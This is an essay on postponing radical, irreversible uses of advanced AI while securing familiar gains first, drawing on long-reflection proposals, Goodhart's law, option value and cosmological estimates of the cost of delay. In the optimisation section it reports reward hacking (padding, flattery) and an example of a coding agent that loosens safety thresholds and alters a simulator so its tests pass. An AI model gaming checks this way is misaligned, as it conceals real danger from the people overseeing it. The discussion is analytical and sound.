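# Securing familiar gains from AI first and leaving radical change for later reflection

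## What is the proposal, and what does it put off?

Under the deferral strategy, people would at first use advanced AI only for outcomes they already endorse, and would postpone radical, hard-to-reverse changes until they had thought them through. The strategy is meant for a time when AI can greatly speed up science and industry, and when somebody may build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Such systems could help find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and could also help send self-copying factories to other stars. A supporter of deferral wants the treatment soon, but the factories only after a long debate about whether to send them.

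The gains to take now include:

- cures for disease
- cheap, clean energy
- a steep fall in poverty
- protection from catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war

The choices to postpone include:

- posthuman change, meaning alterations to human bodies and minds so deep that the result no longer resembles present people
- the creation of large populations of digital minds, which run on computers and may have interests that count morally
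- the settlement of space beyond the solar system

The lists differ in how familiar the outcomes are, not in how large they are. An end to poverty would change billions of lives, but it is a familiar outcome, meaning a state of the world close enough to present life that people's judgements of it are settled. Hardly anyone needs a new theory of value to see that it would be good. A world in which most thinking beings are software is a radical outcome, far enough from present life that people have no settled judgement of it. For example, nobody has a well-tested answer to whether a mind that can copy itself a thousand times should have a thousand votes.

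The postponed choices are also hard to undo. Because the universe is expanding, a probe that leaves at close to the speed of light will eventually pass beyond the reach of anything sent after it. If it can build copies of itself, one small craft could end up controlling whole star systems. Switching off a population of digital minds might amount to mass killing, if those minds have interests. People who rewrite their own motives may no longer want to change them back. Lock-in is the general term for a decision or situation that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

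Some cases don't clearly belong on either list. A drug that stops ageing could be described as ordinary medicine or as the start of a new kind of human life, and supporters of deferral could reasonably disagree about which list it belongs on.

Deferral assumes that capable AI systems exist and restricts what people do with them, whereas a pause in AI development temporarily stops developers from building more capable ones. A pause therefore delays everything those systems might do, including finding cures. Somebody could favour both, pausing until developers can control their systems and then deferring radical change.

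The proposal postpones radical change rather than banning it permanently, so it needs an end, whether a date or a condition such as broad agreement. A supporter may hope that humanity will one day fill the galaxy, and object only to letting the first people able to do so decide the matter within a few years of gaining that ability. Research in medicine, physics or moral philosophy could still run as fast as AI allows, provided that nobody uses the results to take one of the postponed steps.

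### Earlier versions of the idea

The best-known precursor is in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, sorted such catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form. He estimated the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six and the part due to AI at one in ten, as the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes. He thought a period with odds like these could not last, because humanity would either bring the risk down within a few centuries or destroy itself.

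His strategy for humanity has three phases:

1. *Existential security.* Humanity reaches a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. This takes work on each separate threat, and also norms and institutions that keep the total down afterwards.
2. *The long reflection.* With the danger past, people take as much time as they need to compare the futures open to them and to judge which is best. Ord expected moral philosophy to be central, with science, engineering, economics and political theory needed to establish which futures are feasible.
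3. *Achieving our potential.* Humanity acts on what it has concluded.

Survival comes first because a civilisation must survive to do its philosophy later. In Ord's view, people should be confident enough in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each bold step that might fix the future's course, such as genetically improving human biology, but they don't need a finished theory of the good. Meanwhile, life and progress in most areas would carry on. He compared this to the Renaissance, an intellectual project that ran for centuries while people got on with everything else.

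He also suggested minimising lock-in as a guiding principle, but noted that a lasting commitment to avoid existential catastrophe is itself a form of lock-in. He proposed accepting a small lock-in to prevent much larger ones, perhaps like a constitution, which later generations can amend, but only with great difficulty.

Ord's phases leave open what early advanced AI should be used for. William MacAskill, the philosopher who promoted the idea of a long reflection with Ord, came closer to the deferral strategy in a 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. He imagined humanity cutting extinction risk to nearly zero, perhaps fixing poverty and other especially bad problems along the way, and then keeping its options open while its moral understanding slowly improved. He said it would be reckless to simply tell obedient, extremely clever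 AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, even though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find. He preferred that the systems supply arguments and that people judge them, at least at first. More recently, he has used the word "viatopia" for the kind of intermediate state he has in mind, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

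Proposals for how long the reflection would last differ by a factor of thousands. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, lists several in its reference entry *Long reflection*. Ord's figure is "centuries (or more)". Hilary Greaves and colleagues, in a 2019 research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, wrote of "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Wei Dai, an essayist on AI and philosophy, suggested "thousands or millions of years" in 2019, and MacAskill, in a 2018 interview, suggested perhaps "a million years".

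MacAskill's reasoning is about proportion, and none of these numbers comes from a calculation of how long moral inquiry takes. In another 2018 interview, he pictured ten billion people debating for ten thousand years and compared this to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. Ten thousand years out of a billion corresponds to about seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years to about a month. The comparison makes the wait look like a small sacrifice, but it covers only the share of time used and leaves out what people who live and die during the wait would lose. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any society could hold off irreversible change for so long without something close to a world government.

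### A guardian machine and a machine for limited tasks

Ord and MacAskill wanted delay because people do not yet know what is worth doing. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reached a similar conclusion because he worried about dangerous technology. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) described a machine moderately more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would cover both of the lists above. The machine would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, water and housing. It would also prevent the development of technologies that threatened this work, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel acknowledged was arbitrary.

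Goertzel's case has five premises: nobody can in practice halt technological advance; as technology advances, small groups can do more and more damage with less money and skill; human institutions are losing the ability to watch for this; a guardian of limited intelligence is much easier to build than a superintelligence that can be relied on to bring about a good future; and a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. The first four premises are empirical, while the last is a value judgement and makes the plan a deferral. Goertzel returned to the idea a year later, in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that a loss of motivation was the most likely reason why the singularity (runaway growth of machine intelligence beyond the human level) might fail to arrive in the next few centuries. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*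 (Goertzel, 2012) considered two purposes for the same machine: to delay the singularity until humanity understands it better, or to prevent it for ever. Because the machine is the same in both cases, a deferral of this kind could turn into a ban without anyone building anything new.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed in a 2012 paper. They suggested that programming a safe guardian would require solving most or all of the problems involved in programming a safe superintelligence. If they are right, the interim machine does little to reduce the technical difficulty that made people want an interim.

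Goertzel called his own proposal odious and compared it to government, which he thought both odious and necessary. In a reply to critics, he considered a case in which researchers learn after twenty years how to launch a good superintelligence, but the guardian makes everyone wait another 180. He saw no great harm in this, since people would be living well and would not be dying in the meantime. This reply depends on his counting the abolition of involuntary death among the early gains. If it were among the changes left for later, several generations would die during those 180 years.

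Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, arrived at his own sequence, mainly for engineering reasons. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set out an ambitious goal for a superintelligence. Roughly, it would do what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, insofar as those wishes agreed. He later came to think this was far too hard for a first attempt. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) turned to a more modest machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. A task-based AGI uses limited effort and resources to carry out a short-term goal that its users give it, and then the job is over. His toy example is a system that can paint all cars pink without turning everything within its reach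 into pink cars.

There are several reasons to think such a machine would be safer than one that pursues long-range goals by itself. It can ask its users what they meant, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Its designers also have less to specify. An instruction to cure cancer without killing the patients or causing other havoc is hard to make precise, but probably easier than a full account of everything that matters. On this plan, the first AI performs a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and a later one tries to fulfil humanity's deeper values.

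The deferral strategy shares a drawback with limited tasks. Whoever directs the machine has unusual power for as long as they use it, and so is continually tempted to use it for themselves. If a machine acted on everyone's extended wishes from the start, its makers would face that temptation mostly while building it.

### Whose loss counts

How bad a delay is depends partly on which lives count, and moral philosophers disagree about that. On the total view, all lives count equally, including those of people who will exist only if others act in certain ways. On a person-affecting view, benefits and harms count only if they fall on people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating new people has no value in itself.

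Painless extinction would be an immense loss on the total view, because of all the lives that would never happen, but on a person-affecting view the loss is confined to people who were alive or on their way regardless. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Ord has admitted that when he was younger he sometimes took comfort in the idea that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all, since merely possible people cannot suffer from never existing. He has since changed his mind.

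On the total view, delaying space settlement by a century loses the lives that the unused stars could have supported, a loss Nick Bostrom called astronomical waste in a 2003 paper. On a person-affecting view, settlers who never come to exist have lost nothing, but a patient alive today who dies while society debates a radical treatment for ageing has lost a great deal. Which delays do serious harm therefore depends on the moral view, and someone unsure between the two has to consider both kinds of loss.

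### What the proposal depends on

The long reflection began as an idea about the distant future, and its proponents could leave the details to later generations. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, has since turned his work to advanced AI. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that society was "careening" towards a future for which nobody has a worked-out vision. Asked what a good society would look like once such AI exists, he had "no clue". If that is still the case when advanced AI arrives, people will have to decide whether to use it without knowing what they want to achieve with it.

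Whether deferral is the right response depends first on whether the risk it removes outweighs the losses it causes, which include cosmic resources that go unused and the lives of people who die before the postponed benefits reach them. Waiting removes risk only if people use the time to make a dangerous step safer or to avoid a bad choice they would otherwise have made, and they remain exposed to other dangers while they wait. The answer also depends on whether people can have the cures without also releasing the means of radical change, whether they could maintain the postponement for decades or centuries without freezing society or giving somebody too much power, and whether they would choose any better at the end of it.

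## Why begin with outcomes that people already endorse?

Utilitarians, Catholics and followers of Kant give different accounts of what makes an act right, but nearly all of them want a child with malaria to get treatment. They would probably disagree about whether to fill a distant galaxy with digital minds. The case for starting with familiar outcomes rests on this disagreement and on how hard a radical choice is to undo.

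### Where moral views come apart

Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) begins with the observation that even when two traits are closely correlated, the person with the most of one seldom has the most of the other. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but in a large group, the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. "Strength" is therefore a useful word for comparing a boxer with a frail pensioner, but a poor one for ranking champions.

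Happiness follows the same pattern. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest on positive emotion and African countries on how meaningful people find their lives. Children learn the word from easy cases, such as a healthy millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Because these cases fit several definitions, two people can learn slightly different concepts and not notice until someone asks whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

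Alexander thinks that people learn morality in this way too. Moral systems with very different principles agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, and a system that got such cases wrong would never have seemed plausible. But if their followers had unlimited power, they would pursue very different outcomes. A utilitarian might turn the matter of the universe into nervous tissue experiencing euphoria, which many religious believers would find abominable. Alexander compared this to the railway map of the San Francisco Bay Area, where several lines share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region. Passengers on the shared stretch don't need to know which line they are on.

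Population ethics involves a choice of this kind. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 blog post, contrasts the total view with critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold and subtracts value if it is below. Suppose AI could create a trillion digital minds, each with a welfare of 1, just enough to make life worth living. On the total view, this adds a trillion units of value. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 3, each mind subtracts 2, so creating them all loses two trillion. We hardly have to choose between these views while new people arrive slowly, through pregnancy.

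Alexander said that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on what people mean by it. Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks should do what is right. But that person still has to find out what the facts are, and when thoughtful people disagree this much about extreme cases, many of them must be mistaken.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI could learn human values, drew a more pessimistic lesson in *Goodhart: Endgame*. Several models of a person's preferences can fit everything the person says and does, yet contradict each other in strange enough situations. Steiner doubts that those situations include a wonderful world that we could find if we had the correct model. He expects the idea of a human preference to stop making sense there, and wants AI systems to be conservative about creating such situations. If he is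 right, later reflection may have nothing to discover, which would support staying near familiar life permanently rather than temporarily.

A commenter on Steiner's post pointed out that every option may be unfamiliar, because people want advanced AI so that it can invent new things. Even a cure for Alzheimer's disease would change retirement and family life. The argument from settled judgement therefore gives a way to rank outcomes by how far they are from present experience, but not a point at which to stop.

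### What strong optimisation does to a target

The disagreement becomes more dangerous when a powerful machine acts on one side of it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot trained against a second model that scores its answers. The scoring model learned from examples in which longer answers were better, so it gives longer answers higher scores. The chatbot then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where the extra length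 helps.

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several ways that optimising a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. Two matter most here. A measure that contains random error always overstates the best-looking options, since part of their high score is luck. More seriously, selecting for a high score can push a system into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal, which the paper calls extremal Goodhart. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this problem may not appear until optimisation is strong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in current systems, where higher scores go with better answers early in training, but harder optimisation then leads to padding and flattery.

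A written statement of human values is also a measure, and a very powerful AI would look for the world that scores highest on it. The people who wrote it can check it against cases they know, but that world is probably unlike any case they checked.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) turns this worry into a theorem about agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. A robot that acts at random falls over and leaves the world much as it was, whereas a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal rebuilds the world in a form that people would almost certainly hate. To prevent this, designers have to give the machine enough information about their values to pick out safe outcomes, and they need many fallbacks because any particular outcome may turn out to be impossible. Let *p* be the best average chance that a capable agent has of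 bringing about any one particular outcome. The information they supply must then be at least 1/*p* times a quantity that grows as safe outcomes become harder to identify, so the multiplier is a million if *p* is one in a million.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this only by letting outcomes in the same cluster share a value. Human values have more structure. Someone who knows that torture is bad in one city doesn't need to be told that it is bad in the next. The theorem describes a way for strong optimisation to end in disaster, but it doesn't establish how well that description fits real machines.

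Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the effect of maximizing an imperfect measure depends on how its errors are distributed. They treat the measure as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal as the measure rises without limit. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising too. When the errors are independent of the goal and the goal has four times their variance, the goal rises by about 80% of any further rise in the measure. In their other case, huge errors are much more common than huge values of the goal, and they tend to occur where the goal is low. Raising the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. Nobody knows which case better describes the errors in a statement of human values, and people can't easily find out without pushing the measure to extremes.

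A second result by Marklund and colleagues, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging for deferral. Under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimisation improves on the present even when the goal is imperfect. However, the proof doesn't provide a way to find the right amount.

A familiar target also doesn't guarantee a familiar outcome. In an example from the same paper, a utility company asks a coding agent to reduce power cuts and to keep its software passing simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Everyone endorses fewer power cuts, but their settled judgement is about a whole state of affairs in which the lights stay on and the grid is still safe. The deferral strategy needs AI systems that respect all of it.

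### What a chance to decide later is worth

Moral disagreement makes waiting better than acting on the best available guess only if the choice is hard to reverse, so that acting now destroys the chance to act on better information. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

An invented example shows how it works. A radical, irreversible choice has a 0.6 chance of turning out well, with a value of 100, and a 0.4 chance of turning out badly, with a value of −50. Staying with familiar outcomes is worth 10. People can choose now, or reflect first and act on the verdict:

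- *Choose now.* The radical option is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. This beats 10, so people who must decide today should go ahead.
- *Wait for a perfect verdict.* People go ahead only if the option is good, and otherwise keep the familiar outcome. The result is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64.
- *Wait for a verdict that is right 80% of the time.* It approves a good option with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. In the remaining 0.44 of cases, people stay with the familiar outcome. The result is 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 50 + 0.44 × 10 = 48.4.
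- *Wait for an uninformative verdict.* People know no more than before and go ahead anyway, for 40.

The loss from delay must be subtracted from each of the last three figures. Waiting for the perfect verdict is worthwhile if that loss is less than 24, and waiting for the 80% verdict is worthwhile if it is less than 8.4. An uninformative verdict is not worth any delay. Whether reflection is informative and how much would be lost by delay are empirical questions.

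Moderately good reflection may also be worthless if it isn't reliable enough to overrule people's first guess. With these numbers, a verdict that is right less than about 69% of the time should not change anyone's mind, because the radical option would still be worth more than 10 even after a rejection.

Confident people gain little by waiting. Someone who gives the radical option a 0.95 chance of turning out well values choosing it today at 92.5 and waiting for a perfect verdict at 95.5, a gain of only 3. People who agreed on the payoffs could therefore still disagree about deferral, because some are more confident than others that the radical option would turn out well.

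If people could abandon a failed attempt and return to the familiar outcome with no loss, they could try the radical option at once and get the full 64 without any reflection. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against experience, and proposed reflecting while expanding into space. This is good advice for experiments that people can stop, but much weaker advice for self-copying probes.

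Another reason to start with familiar gains is that they would help a society pursue almost any aim it later chose. MacAskill makes this argument in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A teenager who doesn't know what career they want can still know that a good education will keep options open. Similarly, a society that hasn't decided what to aim for can still benefit from material abundance, scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe, which are also good in themselves.

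### Is this only a preference for the present?

An opponent can reply that people trust familiar outcomes merely because they are used to them. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. Their evidence includes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the more reliable service.

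Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for when somebody thinks that raising some quantity would make things worse. The test is to ask whether lowering it would also make things worse. A person who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Few of the possible levels can have that property, so the person needs to explain why the present one does. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

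Bostrom and Ord applied this to the human lifespan. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, had expressed many misgivings about medicine that would lengthen healthy life. It also said it would not favour shortening people's lives and did not consider the present average ideal. Bostrom and Ord replied that if the council thought both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it had to explain why the present length happened to be the right one.

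A stronger version, the Double Reversal Test, starts with a scenario in which something in the environment is about to shorten healthy lives, and a treatment can slow ageing just enough to cancel the effect. Most people would want the treatment. Years later, the harmful factor is about to vanish, and people will live longer than they do today unless somebody intervenes. If it would be absurd for people to take up heavy smoking to keep their lifespan the same, then the longer lives are welcome, and it is hard to see why people should refuse the treatment in a world where the harmful factor never appeared.

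This is a serious problem for anyone who would postpone a treatment for ageing only because very long lives seem strange. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost or risk of a transition can justify leaving things alone. But they point out that uncertain results can also turn out unexpectedly good. An early hominid wondering whether to become as intelligent as a modern human could not have foreseen music or literature.

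A supporter of deferral can answer that irreversibility, unlike familiarity, is a reason for caution that passes the test. In the invented example, waiting can still be the better choice even though the radical option is worth four times as much as the familiar one. Someone who waits because a choice is irreversible isn't claiming that the present is best. The same person can also apply the test in the other direction. A binding decision never to settle other stars would be a mistake for the same reason as settling them at once, because either would make a choice permanent before anyone knew whether it was right.

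The lifespan story also depends on people being able to reverse the change. Their refusal to take up smoking is informative because they could do it. Nobody could recall a wave of interstellar probes, so failing to recall them would be no evidence that people were glad of the launch. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of possibilities is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one.

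The argument from irreversibility supports postponing only choices that are hard to undo. It gives no reason to postpone taking a strange drug that wears off by morning. Irreversibility is also a reason not to wait, because deaths during the delay are permanent and some galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands.

### Wrongs that people have not noticed

Settled judgements can be badly wrong. *For A Deep Reflection* argues for delay on the grounds that people who settled space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. But the same history also raises a problem for a strategy that begins with what people already endorse. A slave-owning society that followed this strategy might have used its new machines to make plantations more productive. Today, cheap energy and better biotechnology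 could lower the price of meat and put more animals in factory farms, and many people would count the cheaper food as a gain.

An unnoticed wrong can make waiting harmful even when the delay itself does no damage. Suppose that the familiar outcome in the invented example is really worth −30, although everyone believes it is worth 10. With the 80% verdict, people still keep the familiar outcome in 0.44 of cases, so the true result falls from 48.4 to 48 − 4 − 13.2 = 30.8, which is less than the 40 they would have got by choosing at once.

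A defender can reply that people can still reform ordinary life while they defer radical change. Campaigners overturned segregation laws without first deciding what humanity should do with the galaxy, and people could end factory farming during the wait, so the −30 need not last. A wrong on one planet is also easier to stop than one that has spread to thousands of star systems. MacAskill notes that past generations were confident about their ideal societies, many of which look dystopian now. This counts more strongly against acting on today's vision of a radical future than against acting on today's judgement of a cure.

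The defender can also set a stricter standard and count something as an early gain only if those it harms would endorse it. This would easily admit a malaria vaccine but rule out cheaper factory-farmed meat. It would also leave fewer gains to pursue at the start and more to argue about. And it would not help the animals already on the farms, which would die before a reform that took decades of reflection.

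## How much of the universe is lost by waiting?

While people leave space alone, nearly all the starlight in the universe goes unused, and every year a few more galaxies move permanently out of reach. On the total view, this loss amounts to an enormous number of lives but a tiny share of the whole, so how bad it is to wait depends heavily on whether people should use the number or the share.

### Bostrom's count of lost lives

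Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster could support. This is the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that the inhabitants would be digital minds, with stars powering their computers. The calculation goes like this:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so all the stars together could support 10⁵⁵.
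3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating a mind's surroundings adds little. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds running at once.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

The figure for a star's computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript about machines nobody has built, and some people doubt that software could be conscious. Bostrom therefore gave a second estimate for ordinary biological humans. If each star supports 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than live on Earth now, the supercluster holds 10²³ people. Dividing that by the number of seconds in a century gives more than 10¹³ lives lost per second of delay, far more people than have ever been born.

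The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand trillion. Bostrom said the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. But a huge loss can still be a small part of a much larger total. Suppose people could use the supercluster for ten billion years, about the lifetime of the Sun. That is 100 million centuries, so a delay of one century would lose one hundred-millionth of the lives, whichever estimate is right.

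### The share that moves out of reach

Bostrom counted the energy that stars radiate unused. The expansion of space causes another loss, which Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The space between groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never catch up with the most distant groups. Measured in today's distances, light that set out at the Big Bang can travel at most 62.9 billion light years, and it has already covered 46.4 billion. The remaining 16.5 billion is the radius of the affectable universe, the region that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe.

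This radius of 16.5 billion light years shrinks by about one light year per year. Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the proportional loss of volume is three times that of the radius, or one part in 5.5 billion per year. Ord rounds this to one in five billion, the same figure he gives in *The precipice*. The loss is about three galaxies a year.

A delay of 100 years therefore loses about 2 parts in 100 million, or 300 galaxies. Ten thousand years, the length of the debate MacAskill imagined, loses 2 parts in a million. A million years, the longest period he has suggested, loses 0.02%, or about three million galaxies. The losses become serious only over much longer periods. Ord estimates them at about 2% after 100 million years and 20% after a billion. After about 150 billion years, nothing that leaves our Local Group, the 55 galaxies held together by gravity, could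 reach any other group.

Unused starlight adds little to the loss from waiting. According to Ord, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. If a later civilisation can use that process or a similar one, the light that escapes before it arrives is a small part of the energy available from each star. If it can use only starlight, the loss is proportionally larger, but stars shine for billions or even trillions of years, so a century of light is still a tiny part of their output.

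These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the accelerating expansion has a constant density. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit to how many galaxies people could reach, and they would lose even less by waiting. If dark energy grew denser, expansion would eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and each year of waiting would use up a larger share of the time left. Ord notes that measurements agree with the standard model but don't yet exclude the alternatives.

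### Why compare shares rather than numbers of lives?

Let V be the value of a future in which people settle everything they can reach, and let p be the chance that they get there. Setting out now is worth p × V. Suppose that waiting loses a fraction f of the reachable universe but raises the chance of success by g. Waiting is then worth (p + g) × (1 − f) × V. V cancels when the two values are compared, so waiting is better whenever g is larger than roughly p × f.

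If the universe held a thousand times as many stars, a century's delay would lose a thousand times as many lives, and so would extinction. A reader who is shocked by the 10³⁸ lives lost to delay should therefore be just as shocked by extinction. This is why Bostrom concluded, despite his own figures, that safety matters more than speed. Ord points out that the same reasoning applies to quality. If a year of waiting improved what people did with each galaxy by one part in five billion, that would make up for the galaxies lost during that year.

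The cancellation works only if the benefit of waiting also grows with V. On the total view, waiting a century just to make life on Earth slightly more pleasant would lose far more than it gained, because 300 galaxies could support vastly more people than one planet. To justify the delay, someone who holds that view would have to believe that waiting improves the whole future, or the chance of having one.

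The argument also assumes that twice the resources produce twice the value. Bostrom considered a view on which diversity is part of what makes the world good, so that each additional population adds less than the one before. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, allow that value might instead rise faster than resources. Letting value grow as resources raised to some power k covers both cases. For small losses, the share of value lost is then about k times the share of resources lost. With k = ½, a million-year delay loses 0.01% of the value instead of 0.02%, and with k = 2 it loses 0.04%. The loss would reach 10% only if k were more than 500, and it is hard to think of a moral view that implies a k anywhere near that high.

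Value might also depend on the parts of a civilisation staying in touch, for example if what matters is knowledge that everyone shares. Sandberg and colleagues note that expanding far beyond our own supercluster would then be much less worthwhile, because distant settlements eventually lose contact with each other. Delay would lose less value on this view too, since the most distant galaxies become unreachable first.

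Discounting the future makes a much larger difference. For someone who values each year 1% less than the one before, postponing everything by a century destroys 63% of its value. Any annual discount rate above about one part in five billion outweighs the loss of galaxies. But a person who discounts at 1% a year has almost no reason to care about galaxies, since settlers could not reach even the nearest large one for millions of years, and by then the discount would have reduced its value to almost zero. Ordinary discounting is therefore a reason to want cures sooner, but not a reason to hurry to settle other stars.

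### Speed matters more than the launch date

The share of the affectable universe that people can settle depends heavily on how fast they travel. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within range. In their plan, automated factories first take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. This would take about 31 years, because each new collector supplies power for building more. Electromagnetic guns or lasers then launch the probes. Six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send one kind of probe to every galaxy it could reach.

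Stopping is harder than starting, because a probe has to carry the fuel for braking. In their design the part that lands and copies itself weighs 30 grams. To brake from half the speed of light with a nuclear fission rocket, the probe needs a starting mass about a million times as large, or roughly 30 tonnes. To brake from 80% of the speed of light, it needs a million times a million, and from 99% the probe would outweigh Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each speed to a rocket that could plausibly manage it:

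| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Greatest distance (billion parsecs) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nuclear fission | 1.24 | 116 million |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 2.33 | 762 million |
| 99% | antimatter | 4.09 | 4.13 billion |

(A parsec is about 3.3 light years. The totals are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies.)

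Raising the launch speed of probes from 50% to 99% of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies they can reach by about 36. The expansion of space gradually slows coasting probes, so the distance they cover grows faster than their launch speed, and the number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of that distance. The launch date matters far less. On Ord's figures, a million years of delay shortens the reachable distance by only 0.006%, which a 0.006% increase in speed would offset. If a million years of research made probes 0.1% faster, the gain would be about 15 times the loss.

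People don't have to choose between launching now and waiting, since they could send slow probes now and fast ones later, but the early launch would gain them little. A probe that left at 99% of light speed a million years after one that left at 50% would overtake it about a million years into its own flight, before either had reached the Andromeda galaxy. The early launch would therefore secure only nearby stars. The benefit of research is also limited, because nothing can travel faster than light. A civilisation that can already reach 99% of light speed could at most roughly double its reach.

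Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions are about the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. They estimate that people would have to launch about 30 probes for one to reach each of the most distant galaxies, and this number rises exponentially with the density of the dust. With ten times as much dust, their formula would give hundreds of trillions of probes for each of those galaxies, and they accept that even leaving the Local Group would become difficult. Whether these problems can be solved matters far more to the size of humanity's future than whether the launch happens this century or in ten thousand years.

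### What if somebody else gets there first?

So far the calculation has treated the universe as empty. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the larger the region considered, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled parts of it by the time humans arrive. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate how close such rivals are.

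Hanson and colleagues assume that life has to pass several very unlikely steps before it produces a technological civilisation. If there are n of these steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T grows as T to the power n. With their middle estimate of six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will burn for much longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear long after ours, and it is puzzling that humans are here so early. They suggest that expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby", will soon fill the universe and stop new ones from arising in the space they control, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arrived early.

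The same model explains why we don't see grabby civilisations. If they spread at more than about half the speed of light, their frontier follows closely behind the light that would reveal it, so most observers see nothing until shortly before it arrives. On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

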